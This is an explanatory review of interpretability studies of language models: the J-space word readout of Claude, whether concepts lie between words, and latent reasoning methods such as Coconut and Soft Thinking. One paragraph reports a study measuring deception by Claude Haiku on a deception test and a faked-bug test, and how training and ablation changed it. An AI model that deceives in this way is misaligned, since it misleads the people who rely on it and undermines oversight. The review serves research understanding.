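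Grammar shows the same pattern. The researchers gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective and asked for the next word. Claude answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. They found similar results for the past tense and for British spelling, where Claude correctly continued with "colour". Claude must have used these properties in both versions, but their names mostly appeared when the researchers asked about them.

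Instructions can also change the word readout without changing what it leaves out. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the readout, but a detector for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly responded. Similar tests with tense, parts of speech and capital letters gave the same result. The remainder seems to reflect what the text actually is, even when the J-space contains what the user asked Claude to imagine.

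Gurnee and colleagues traced how J-lens vectors influenced one another as Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. They found vectors for the intermediate results and for "doubled". Replacing the "doubled" vector with the one for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But replacing the vector for 4 or 17 with one for another number had almost no effect. They conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space, which receives only the result.

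They also report that most of the influence on the output in these graphs passes through the remainder. This is the closest the study comes to measuring how much the remainder contributes to the computation at its natural size. The measurement is approximate, because the method holds attention patterns fixed and a state can be split into J-lens vectors in more than one way. But it suggests that the success of swapping a word like "doubled" doesn't show that the words do most of the computation. The words can carry the result that decides the answer while the remainder does much of the computation needed to reach it.

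In a comparison with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), an AI investigator used J-lens readouts to examine the conversation in which Claude answered an English message in Russian. It found nothing specific to Russian before the word "vodka", whereas the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian before that point. If the descriptions are right, the readout missed information that affected Claude's reply. But the researchers used the NLA's findings as the correct answers, and the investigator saw only the top 25 tokens at one layer.

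### What Claude can do without its strongest words

Swaps change one concept at a time. To test the J-space more broadly, the researchers removed the state's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. They did this at three strengths, which differed in the range of layers affected. They did not remove components for tokens among the model's ten most likely next outputs, so that the ablation would mainly affect unspoken steps.

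The heaviest version reduced two-hop accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary documents, most next-word predictions changed much less. Those that did change often depended on something Claude had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The altered model still wrote plausible text, but its predictions were more generic.

The researchers then tried fourteen tasks:

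| Result for Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even with the heaviest ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Multi-hop reasoning, trivia, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
| Held up much better with written steps than without | School maths problems, tested both ways |

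Arithmetic survives the ablation better when Claude writes out the steps, because it doesn't have to keep every intermediate result in its hidden states. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21", later positions can read the 21 from the text. When Claude answers directly, it has to carry the 21 internally, where the ablation can remove it. The ablation also spares the most likely next tokens, which probably helps because it protects the 21 just as Claude is about to write it.

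Gurnee and colleagues say the tasks Claude still did well on need only simple classification, comparison or factual recall. But trivia questions also require factual recall, and Claude did badly on them. A more obvious difference is that most of the tasks it still did well on let it choose an option or copy an answer, while most of the others require it to produce one. Longer answers also give errors more chances to build up, but length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude still did fairly well on written-out maths, which takes many tokens.

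Good performance after the ablation doesn't prove that Claude used the remainder, either. A typical state has about 25 active J-lens vectors, so removing ten leaves others in place. The ablation may also damage some of the remainder, because J-lens vectors can overlap with directions that hold other information. The results show which abilities are sensitive to losing the strongest words, but they don't cleanly separate abilities that rely on the J-space from those that rely on the remainder.

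An experiment on attention heads supports the general pattern. The researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that seemed best suited to passing J-space content between positions. Claude then reported an implanted thought in 9% of trials, down from 54%. In ordinary text, its top choice for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the researchers switched off randomly chosen heads.

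### What counts as automatic

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare these results with conscious and unconscious processing in people. The two cognitive neuroscientists helped develop the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. They think the J-space plays a similar role in deliberate reasoning, while routine processing happens outside it. They point out that a visual illusion can change what people say they see without affecting their movements. Likewise, Claude could say that a passage was French while continuing it in Spanish.

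If the comparison is right, a word readout is somewhat like a person's account of their own thoughts, and can omit most of what goes into a skilled action. It may also explain the action wrongly. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

They also note that the J-space "was built to capture" reportability, which makes its success in tests of verbal report less surprising. Building the concept vectors independently helps, but the researchers still use the lens to divide them, so the part that affects words most is likely to end up in the J-space component. Two-hop reasoning is a better test, although the answer is still a word.

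The distinction between automatic and flexible tasks has a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. On that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space is true whatever the experiments show. They admit they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. Someone would have to classify the tasks before running the experiment to make the claim testable.

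Dehaene and Naccache suggest borrowing tests that researchers use to separate conscious from unconscious processing in people. One is trace conditioning, in which a person learns to associate two events. According to their theory, people can learn the association unconsciously if the events overlap, but not if a second or two separates them. Jack Lindsey, who led the Anthropic study, proposed a version for Claude in which a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. The prediction came from research on people, so it isn't circular in the same way. But attention lets Claude look back at "violin" directly, which weakens the comparison with human memory.

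Another borrowed test measures whether someone can deliberately avoid an answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude fail about five times as often when asked to name a different country. The test covered 63 such items.

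This result complicates the claim that Claude needs the J-space to report a concept. Information about France survived the early layers even after the researchers removed its J-lens vector there. It might have come from the remainder, from related words such as "Paris", or from the original clues, which later layers could read again. The earlier tests don't contradict this, because they held the coordinates fixed throughout the workspace. Removing "France" in the late layers did make Claude less likely to say it, so a word that is unnecessary for a task at one depth can still be important for it at another.

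Claude may also reason with non-verbal content that these experiments can't identify. Gurnee and colleagues point out that people can think deliberately with images as well as words, and accept that Claude's workspace may include more than the J-space. Any part of the workspace that doesn't match a few vocabulary items would be counted in the remainder, even if Claude used it for deliberate reasoning.

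The study's training experiment is consistent with the model using information that the word readout leaves out. Training Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles lowered its score on a deception test from 0.38 to 0.05. The researchers then removed 63 words related to ethics and reflection from the J-space of both versions. The scores rose to 0.48 without the training and 0.23 with it, so the gap between the versions shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. The remaining gap may come from other words or from something that the lens doesn't capture. On a separate test about a faked software bug, removing a longer list of such words reversed almost all of the improvement from training.

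### A test that doesn't depend on naming the concept

The existing results fit two explanations. The remainder may handle routine processing while flexible reasoning depends on words, or Claude may also reason flexibly with the remainder in ways that word-based tests tend to miss. Asking Claude for the first letter of a character count comes close to separating these explanations, but Claude still needs the number's English name to answer, such as "forty" to answer "F".

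A better test would give Claude an unfamiliar rule that uses the count without naming it, such as putting a full stop after any line longer than the one above it and a comma after any shorter line. Researchers could build a vector for line length from Claude's average states on lines of different lengths, without using the lens. They could split it as before and swap each part at its natural size while holding the other part fixed. The word "longer" might appear in the readout once Claude had compared the lines, so they would need to let that word change and hold only the words for the counts fixed.

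If swapping the remainder changed the punctuation, Claude would be following a new rule using a count that the readout doesn't name. If only the J-space component changed the punctuation, the case for a verbal workspace would be much stronger. The same swaps could also show what controls ordinary line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues found that line breaks don't follow the number words, but they don't report swapping the remainder to test whether the breaks follow it.

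## Are there concepts between existing words?

A line's length in characters has an exact name, whatever form Claude stores it in. Other things that a model represents might have no exact name because they fall between the words people use. "Between" can mean at least three things. A blend mixes two named concepts, like a vector halfway between the vectors for "France" and "Japan". A value on a continuum lies on a scale that words divide coarsely, like a shade of blue-green. An unnamed category is a stable grouping that has no word of its own. People have many of these too, such as the acquaintances they know well enough to greet but not to invite to dinner.

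Geometry alone can't show that a model has concepts between existing words, because there is a point halfway between any two vectors, whether or not it means anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) sets two conditions for treating the points between known concepts as meaningful. The model has to produce such states by itself, from natural input, and its later layers have to respond to them as in-between values.

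### Half of one country and half of another

One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gave Claude blends that no real text would produce. The researchers took ordinary sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and filled the gap with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings:

e_mix = (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

The input is exactly country B at α = 0 and exactly country A at α = 1. The experiment used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, moved α from 0 to 1, and recorded the hidden state at the mixed token after every layer.

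They then measured the projection share, which is how far the state has moved along the straight line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state. If h(α) is the state at one layer for a given mixture, then

share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. It doesn't involve the Jacobian lens, so a flaw in the lens can't affect it.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α, so a mixture with 30% of country A had a share of around 0.3. From about 38% of the way through the model, the share stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped from one to the other at some threshold. The researchers also measured how much α had to change for the share to go from 0.1 to 0.9, which would be 0.8 if the response were perfectly proportional. In Claude, this change fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth.

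An average share of 0.5 could come from states halfway between the two countries, or from a mix of states near one country and states near the other. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at individual trials with the most ambiguous mixtures. In the early layers, most shares were near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace layers, most were near 0 or 1. About halfway through the model, the shares in the J-space part of the state had already split into two groups, while many trials were still near 0.5 in the rest of the state.

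Claude therefore represented the blend, but only for a while, and the blend lasted longest in the part of its internal state that a word readout misses. By the time the J-lens starts to work, it already ranks one of the two countries highly, even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

Claude can hold more than one concept at a time, so a limit of one doesn't explain this result. In another of the study's experiments, Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied an unrelated sentence. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the readout alternated between words for the two subjects. When one subject appeared at a token, the other appeared there too 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control where the two couldn't interact. Two ideas can evidently be present together without merging. The countries may have competed because the sentence had room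 for only one of them.

The experiment is good evidence that Claude resolves this kind of blend into a concept it already has. But the input was artificial, and both alternatives were familiar words with their own tokens, so Claude had an easy way to resolve it. The projection share also doesn't measure movement away from the line between the two pure states. Suppose the pure-B state is (0, 0) and the pure-A state is (4, 0). A state at (0, 3) has a share of 0, although it is three units away from pure B. If some mixtures had produced a third concept away from the line, the share would not have shown it.

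### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, had already found similar jumps in open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the states A and B at the last tokens of two prompts, just after the first layer. They then moved the state in small steps from A to B, ran the remaining layers each time, and measured how far the final state had moved:

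d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F stands for the rest of the model. In one pair, the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The distance hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the distance hardly changed stable regions, because small changes inside them have little effect on the output.

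They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while in untrained models the distance grew almost evenly. Other model families except Gemma gave similar results. So a point between two unrelated states usually behaves like one of them, which fits the result for the blended countries.

Some pairs of prompts showed no jump. Between "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same words ending in "dust", the distance grew in nearly a straight line. Janiak and colleagues think both prompts lie in a single region. If so, a region can cover more than one word, and its members may have nothing in common except that the model predicts similar text after them. Such a region would be a kind of unnamed category, though people could describe it in a phrase.

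The evidence for this is thin. The clearest examples are three pairs of similar prompts in the smallest model, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger models from the same family. Janiak and colleagues suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts, so larger models might separate "mist" from "dust" as well.

### The circle of weekdays

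Weekdays are the best-studied case of a possible continuum. Interpretability researchers often assume that a model represents each concept as a single direction, and that moving further along it means more of that concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for concepts that need at least two dimensions. Their definition excludes any concept that splits into statistically independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog.

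To find candidate features that span more than one dimension, researchers grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions and rebuilt hidden states from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

A circle holds relations that a set of separate labels doesn't. If each day had its own direction at right angles to the others, all seven would be equally far apart, and nothing in the vectors would show that Tuesday follows Monday. On an ideal circle, day k is at

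(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are 0.87 radii apart and days three apart are 1.95 radii apart. Sunday is next to Monday, and a model could add two days by turning the vector about 103 degrees.

Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles in their hidden states for sums like "two days after Monday". But Gupta and colleagues cite later work by Feucht and others, who found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for such cyclic problems. So finding a circle doesn't prove that the model calculates with it.

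The circle also has points between the days. Suppose each day's score is the inner product of its vector with the hidden state. A state halfway along the arc from Monday to Tuesday would score 0.90 for both of those days and 0.22 for Sunday and Wednesday. A reader could work out the exact position from the scores, but not from the top word alone. The scores would therefore preserve a real continuum between weekdays, even though it would be hard to see in a ranked list of words.

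Engels and colleagues found that early times of day moved the state towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next. This suggested that "late on Monday" might lie between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, by combining 22 clock times with each day. They found the same shifts, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

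They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the state halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). Moving the state by the same distance outside the plane, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. Llama seems to represent "late on Monday" as "Monday" plus "late", which two ordinary words can express.

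A position between two days could also mean that the model is unsure which one is right. The researchers tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the odds became more even, the state moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it, and stayed lined up with one of the two days. At even odds, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre. A ranked list might show the same day at the top throughout, but that day's score would probably fall.

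In ordinary web text, the states for the seven days of the week form separate clusters once the shift caused by context is subtracted. Before that, in tens of thousands of excerpts ending in a day of the week, the states for each day were so widely scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps. The researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and found that the context had moved all seven states together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 radii.

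The weekday circle therefore fails both conditions for a continuum. Text doesn't reliably put states between the days, and steering a state there doesn't produce an in-between meaning. When Gupta and colleagues steered the state around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Wurgaft and others had earlier found smooth changes, but they steered at a late layer, where little processing remains before the output.

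These results are consistent with Engels and colleagues' main claim, since seven points in a circle still need two dimensions. They are also weak evidence about other scales, because weekdays are separate and each has its own token. Some of the step pattern came from the scores of the weekday tokens, although a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues removed those tokens. They suggest testing colour next, which would be a fairer test because shades vary continuously and most have no common name.

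### Counting along a curve

Character counts provide stronger evidence of a scale that a model actually uses. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an earlier Anthropic paper by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines. The researchers found that the model stores the number of characters as a position on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Families of sparse features divide the curve into stretches. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that each respond to one part of an animal's surroundings. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line.

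*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks how such a curve forms in a small model trained only to predict line breaks. The model began to predict them accurately at about the time the curve appeared. Removing the dimensions that held the count had no effect early in training but did more and more harm as the curve formed, so the model evidently came to depend on the count. However, removing all those dimensions doesn't show whether the exact position between two whole numbers matters.

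Every whole number of characters has a numeral, so any loss here comes from the readout, not from a lack of words. In ordinary line-breaking, hardly any numbers appear in Claude's readout. But when Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count the characters in each line silently, the readout from the middle layers included "forty" at the end of a line of 40 characters, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

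A reader could guess from this list that the count was about 40. If Claude stored the count as a position on a curve, nearby counts would have similar vectors, which would explain 39 and 41. "Thirty" and "fifty" are ten characters away and may be on the list only because they resemble the word "forty". The list doesn't show whether Claude held an exact count and the neighbours appeared alongside it, or was unsure of the number.

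Even the top number is often wrong. On Opus 4.5, it matched the true width between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction. Some of these errors may be Claude's own miscounts rather than errors in the readout.

Swapping number words worked even less well. In the experiment that used one vector for many questions, ordinary swaps changed the answer correctly in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. After most failed swaps, Claude still gave the answer that fit the original word. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions it uses for them may differ from the J-lens vectors.

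The directions might differ because Claude stores small numbers as positions on a shared curve. Changing 3 to 5 would then mean moving along the curve, and the difference between the two token vectors might point elsewhere. This is a guess, because the curve in the earlier study held character counts in a different model. But number words can work in some tasks, since shifting the forties to the sixties changed the line length that Claude reported. Whatever the explanation, the poor swaps don't show that Claude represents a number that has no name.

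### Categories that no word picks out

A model could also group things in ways that cut across human categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how language models and people organise meaning, and treats a concept as a trade-off between keeping information and saving space. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids". This memory omits the breed and colour but is still useful for deciding what to do.

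Two learners can make this trade-off differently and end up with different categories. But a model that draws the boundary of "dog" in an unusual place still has a category that "dog" roughly names. This kind of difference supports Hewitt and colleagues' warning that a familiar word can hide a mismatch, but it isn't yet evidence of a category that no word even roughly names. *From Tokens to Thoughts* also cautions that its measures of compression and geometry don't cover every aspect of human abstraction.

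Claude's response to word lists suggests what an unnamed category might look like in a readout. When Claude read a list of animals, the J-lens readout filled with animal words. When a list changed category every twenty words, the old category's words disappeared from the readout within a few words of each change. Gurnee and colleagues think Claude was focusing on the category and representing it through its members.

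If that is right, a category can appear in the readout even if no single word names it. English has no word for things people save from a fire, but a reader who saw "passport", "photographs", "cat" and "laptop" rise and fall together might eventually think of that category. The reader would have to notice that the words belonged together, and a model's categories might be much harder to guess than this one.

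The readouts that Gurnee and colleagues can't interpret are the most obvious place to look for such groupings. The strange tokens may be noise from averaging the Jacobians, with no concept behind them. They may also stand for a concept that has an ordinary word but no token of its own, such as "photosynthesis". A readout would be a serious candidate for a concept outside human vocabulary only if it had real content that the researchers didn't recognise, and even then they might have missed a familiar idea.

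Some sparse autoencoder features have unhelpful top tokens but a plain English description, so strange tokens don't always mean a strange concept. This doesn't show that every feature can be described. An automatic labeller will write a description whether or not it fits, so a label is good evidence that a feature can be described only if people can use the label to predict when the feature will activate.

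Researchers could test the unreadable readouts in a similar way. If the tokens come from noise in the averaging, they should change when the lens is rebuilt from different prompts. This would take fairly little compute, because a lens built from only ten prompts does better than the logit lens and the tuned lens. If the same tokens came back, a method that produces phrases might identify a concept with a longer name. If it found none, researchers could add the unexplained direction to the model's internal states on new prompts and check whether its behaviour changes consistently.

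The best evidence for an unnamed category would be a direction that appears on ordinary text and has a consistent effect, but whose appearances can't be predicted from any short description. AlphaZero's chess concepts come closer to this than anything in these studies of language models, because they helped another system play better but were hard to put into words.

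## Do models reason better when they skip the tokens?

Language models usually tackle hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in sampled tokens, known as a chain of thought. In latent reasoning, the model feeds a vector back into itself instead of a token and writes text only for the answer. If a model's hidden states contain useful content that no word expresses, latent reasoning should work better, because sampling a token discards that content. So far it mostly hasn't, and where it has, the model's training often explains the gain better than the use of vectors does.

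### What sampling interrupts

Later positions can still read the hidden states behind a sampled token, but only in layers above the ones that produced them, because attention in each layer reads what earlier positions held after the layer below. Suppose the 48-layer GPT-2 works out an intermediate result in layer 40. Later positions can first read it in layer 41, which leaves them eight layers to use it. If the next stage of the problem needs ten layers, they can't finish it, however many positions follow.

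Writing the result down solves this problem, because the sampled token goes back into the first layer and all 48 layers can then work on it. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that generating tokens increases a model's "effective depth" and lets it solve harder classes of problems.

The model feeds only the sampled token back to its first layer. If it gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, and then samples "add", the first layer at the next position receives "add" and nothing about "multiply". Traces of "multiply" remain in the earlier hidden states, but later positions can read top-layer states only in their own top layers. The model may also be able to infer "multiply" again from the preceding text.

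A latent reasoner feeds a vector back to its first layer in place of a token, and the vector can carry more information. Each vector also gives the model another pass through its layers, so a latent reasoner might do better than a model that answers immediately simply because of the extra passes.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built the system that much of the later work tests. They call it Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After reading a question, the model uses its last hidden state as the next position's input, in place of a token's embedding:

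input(t + 1) = h_L(t)

It does this a fixed number of times (six for maths problems) and then writes the answer.

Training starts from written solutions. At each stage, the researchers replace one more written step with one or two vectors, until no written steps are left. They score the model only on the text after the vectors, so a vector doesn't have to match the step it replaced.

They tested GPT-2 on GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle gives facts such as "Every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The puzzle has many dead ends, so planning should help.

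| How GPT-2 worked | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's training, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

Most of Coconut's lead of almost 20 points over written steps on ProsQA came from its gradual training. Removing the written steps a few at a time evidently taught GPT-2 to solve these puzzles. The last two rows show models that went through the same training with pause tokens, which are markers with no content, or with nothing at all in place of the vectors. These models did nearly as well as Coconut, so the vectors added at most 1.5 points.

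On GSM8k, the model scored ten points higher with the vectors than with the pause tokens. But it can process all the pause tokens in one pass, while each vector needs another pass. Those extra passes could explain the difference even if the vectors contained nothing that a word couldn't express.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe controlled for training more tightly. They trained GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B to answer immediately, after written steps or after latent steps, using the same data for all three modes. They used Coconut and CODI, which trains a latent reasoner to match some of the hidden states of a model that writes its steps. On the logic puzzles, latent steps scored within 0.4 points of answering immediately. On GSM8k-Aug, a related set of arithmetic problems, latent steps scored between 2.4 points lower and 5.9 points higher than answering immediately, and written steps beat latent steps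 by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

Training one model in three modes may have weakened its latent mode, since models trained only for latent reasoning had a larger advantage on arithmetic. But the result on logic puzzles also held for those models. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut those models' latent reasoning short, the answers almost never changed, even with no latent steps. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of them.

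### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues offered another explanation for Coconut's success on ProsQA. A vector might hold several reasoning paths at once, whereas a written chain has to follow them one at a time. If every dax is both a wug and a zug, one vector could represent both "wug" and "zug", and the next could represent everything that follows from either.

The evidence came from making Coconut switch to text after one or two vectors and measuring the probability it gave each possible next category. In one puzzle, "lempus" led after the first vector with 0.33. After the second, "rorpus" led with 0.87, and it follows from "grimpus", one of the other options at the first step. The first vector had therefore not limited Coconut to "lempus". But any model spreads its probability over several tokens when the next one is uncertain, so this doesn't show that Coconut was searching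 several paths at once.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) shows how a two-layer transformer could use such a search to find out whether one point in a network of links can be reached from another. Each vector holds several search paths at once, so the number of steps depends only on the network's diameter, the largest number of links needed to get from one point to another. With 100 points and a diameter of five, the model needs five vectors. In the best existing result for written steps, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of points, which here means on the order of 10,000. The paper doesn't prove that written steps need that many, and leaves the question for future work. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training could produce such vectors.

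The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a theoretical finding by Xu and Sato that latent steps suit parallel computation, but written steps are better for problems where a model has to approximate the solution by random sampling.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for these parallel paths in trained models. In a pretrained GPT-2 that they fine-tuned with Coconut's method, the final answer already dominated at the first latent step, and the model did not go on to search. Removing the vectors from this model and three others, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one point.

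In small models that learned the task from scratch, by contrast, the vectors favoured the correct next category but also gave substantial weight to the other options. Without the vectors, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Wide models also did better than deep ones. With about 15 million parameters each, a model with two layers and 768 numbers per state reached 96% accuracy, while one with twelve layers and 320 numbers per state reached 72%. This makes sense if a vector needs many numbers to keep several options separate.

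So a model can learn to hold several paths in one vector and come to depend on doing so. But these models had a vocabulary of only 40 tokens and were trained on only one kind of puzzle. The sharp drop in performance without the vectors also doesn't show that written steps would have worked worse.

### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

Coconut's method is harder to use on large models. In small ones, the embedding and unembedding matrices are usually the same, so the last hidden state is in roughly the format that the first layer expects. In models with more than about 7 billion parameters they usually differ. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, get around this by going through the vocabulary. They feed back an average of the token embeddings e_k, weighted by the probabilities p_k that the model has just computed:

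input(t + 1) = p_1·e_1 + p_2·e_2 + …

In practice they keep only the most likely tokens. This needs no training, and the model writes its final answer in the ordinary way.

They justify the method with an approximation. Ideally, a model would work out the answer's probability for each possible next token and average the results. Soft Thinking averages the tokens first and runs the model once:

Σ p_k · P(answer | token k) ≈ P(answer | Σ p_k · token k)

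The two sides are equal only if the model's output probabilities for a mixture are the weighted average of those for its parts. Suppose the answer 7 has a probability of 0.9 after "add" and 0.1 after "multiply". With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the left side is 0.58. If the model treats the mixture as "add" alone, the right side is 0.9.

On QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, Soft Thinking raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 83.8% to 86.3%, with 12% fewer tokens in the correct solutions. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, reached 84.7%. Much of the gain came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Soft Thinking's score there corresponds to 25 correct answers and greedy decoding's to 24, so the comparison depends heavily on single problems. Soft Thinking also adds a rule that ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for several steps, which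 may partly explain why its correct solutions were shorter.

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the same software and got worse results. The averages below are calculated from their scores on eight benchmarks, because some of the paper's printed averages don't match those scores.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
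| Ordinary sampling | 78.5% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| Greedy decoding | 71.6% | 82.6% | 76.8% |
| Soft Thinking | 71.5% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Soft Thinking with random noise | 79.6% | 83.6% | 84.6% |

To find out why, they ran nearly a million reasoning steps on QwQ-32B in three versions, with the mixture, with only its most likely token, and with only its second most likely token. The mixture led to almost the same predictions as the most likely token, and these often differed completely from the predictions the second token led to. They also built mixtures of 60% one token and 40% another and tracked them through the model's layers with the logit lens. Both tokens were detectable in the first two or three layers, but the stronger one dominated after that. Claude similarly settled on one country when researchers gave it a blend of two.

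Soft Thinking therefore tends to behave like greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues' remedy is to add a random number g_k to the logarithm of each probability before mixing:

new weight of token k ∝ exp[(g_k + log p_k) / τ]

When τ is close to zero, the method is the same as ordinary sampling. At higher values, the input is a mixture in which a randomly chosen token has the most weight. With τ at 0.5, the method scored 1 to 1.6 points higher than ordinary sampling. This is some evidence that mixtures help, but the researchers chose 0.5 after trying several values, which could account for part of such a small gain.

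Most steps may also contain very little to preserve. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's mixtures had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%. When the entropy was higher, the likely tokens were usually prepositions or punctuation marks, and keeping both "(" and "{" doesn't help a model explore two ways of solving a problem.

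### Training with soft tokens

Models that have only received single tokens may not have learned to use a mixture of them. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason with "soft" tokens, which are probability-weighted mixtures like those in Soft Thinking, with random noise added. The noise leads the model to produce different lines of reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewards those that reach correct answers, so the training doesn't require written solutions.

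They also trained models with "fuzzy" tokens, which add the same noise to what is almost a single token's embedding and so carry hardly any information about the alternatives. The table shows how Llama 3.2 3B did on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark after training on that benchmark. All versions reasoned in ordinary tokens during the test, and doing so generally worked best whatever the training.

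| Training | Correct on one attempt | Correct on at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary tokens | 49.1% | 78.7% |
| Fuzzy tokens | 48.5% | 81.5% |
| Soft tokens | 44.5% | 82.2% |

Across all the models and datasets, the three kinds of training did about equally well on one attempt, but soft and fuzzy training did better over 32 attempts. In this example, soft training only preserved variety that the model already had and that ordinary training reduced. Sometimes it also improved on the original model. After soft training on GSM8K, the same Llama model solved 58.6% of a set of olympiad problems within 32 attempts, up from 52.3% before training.

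Fuzzy training had most of the same benefits, so the noise seems to matter more than the information in the mixture. The models also did best with ordinary tokens at test time, so soft tokens were more useful for training than for reasoning. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixtures to encourage exploration in training, then returns to ordinary tokens. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning works better with noisy soft tokens than with ordinary ones, but it accepts that a model can't use every possible mixture equally well.

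### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A model that reasons in vectors instead of tokens can do better because each step carries more information, it gets more computation, or it was trained differently. Most of the experiments change at least two of these at once. In the Coconut experiments on GSM8k, the model that wrote out its steps averaged 25 tokens per solution, while Coconut generated about eight. The model with written steps scored higher, but it also made roughly three times as many passes through its layers, so its score doesn't show that a word is as good as a vector at each step.

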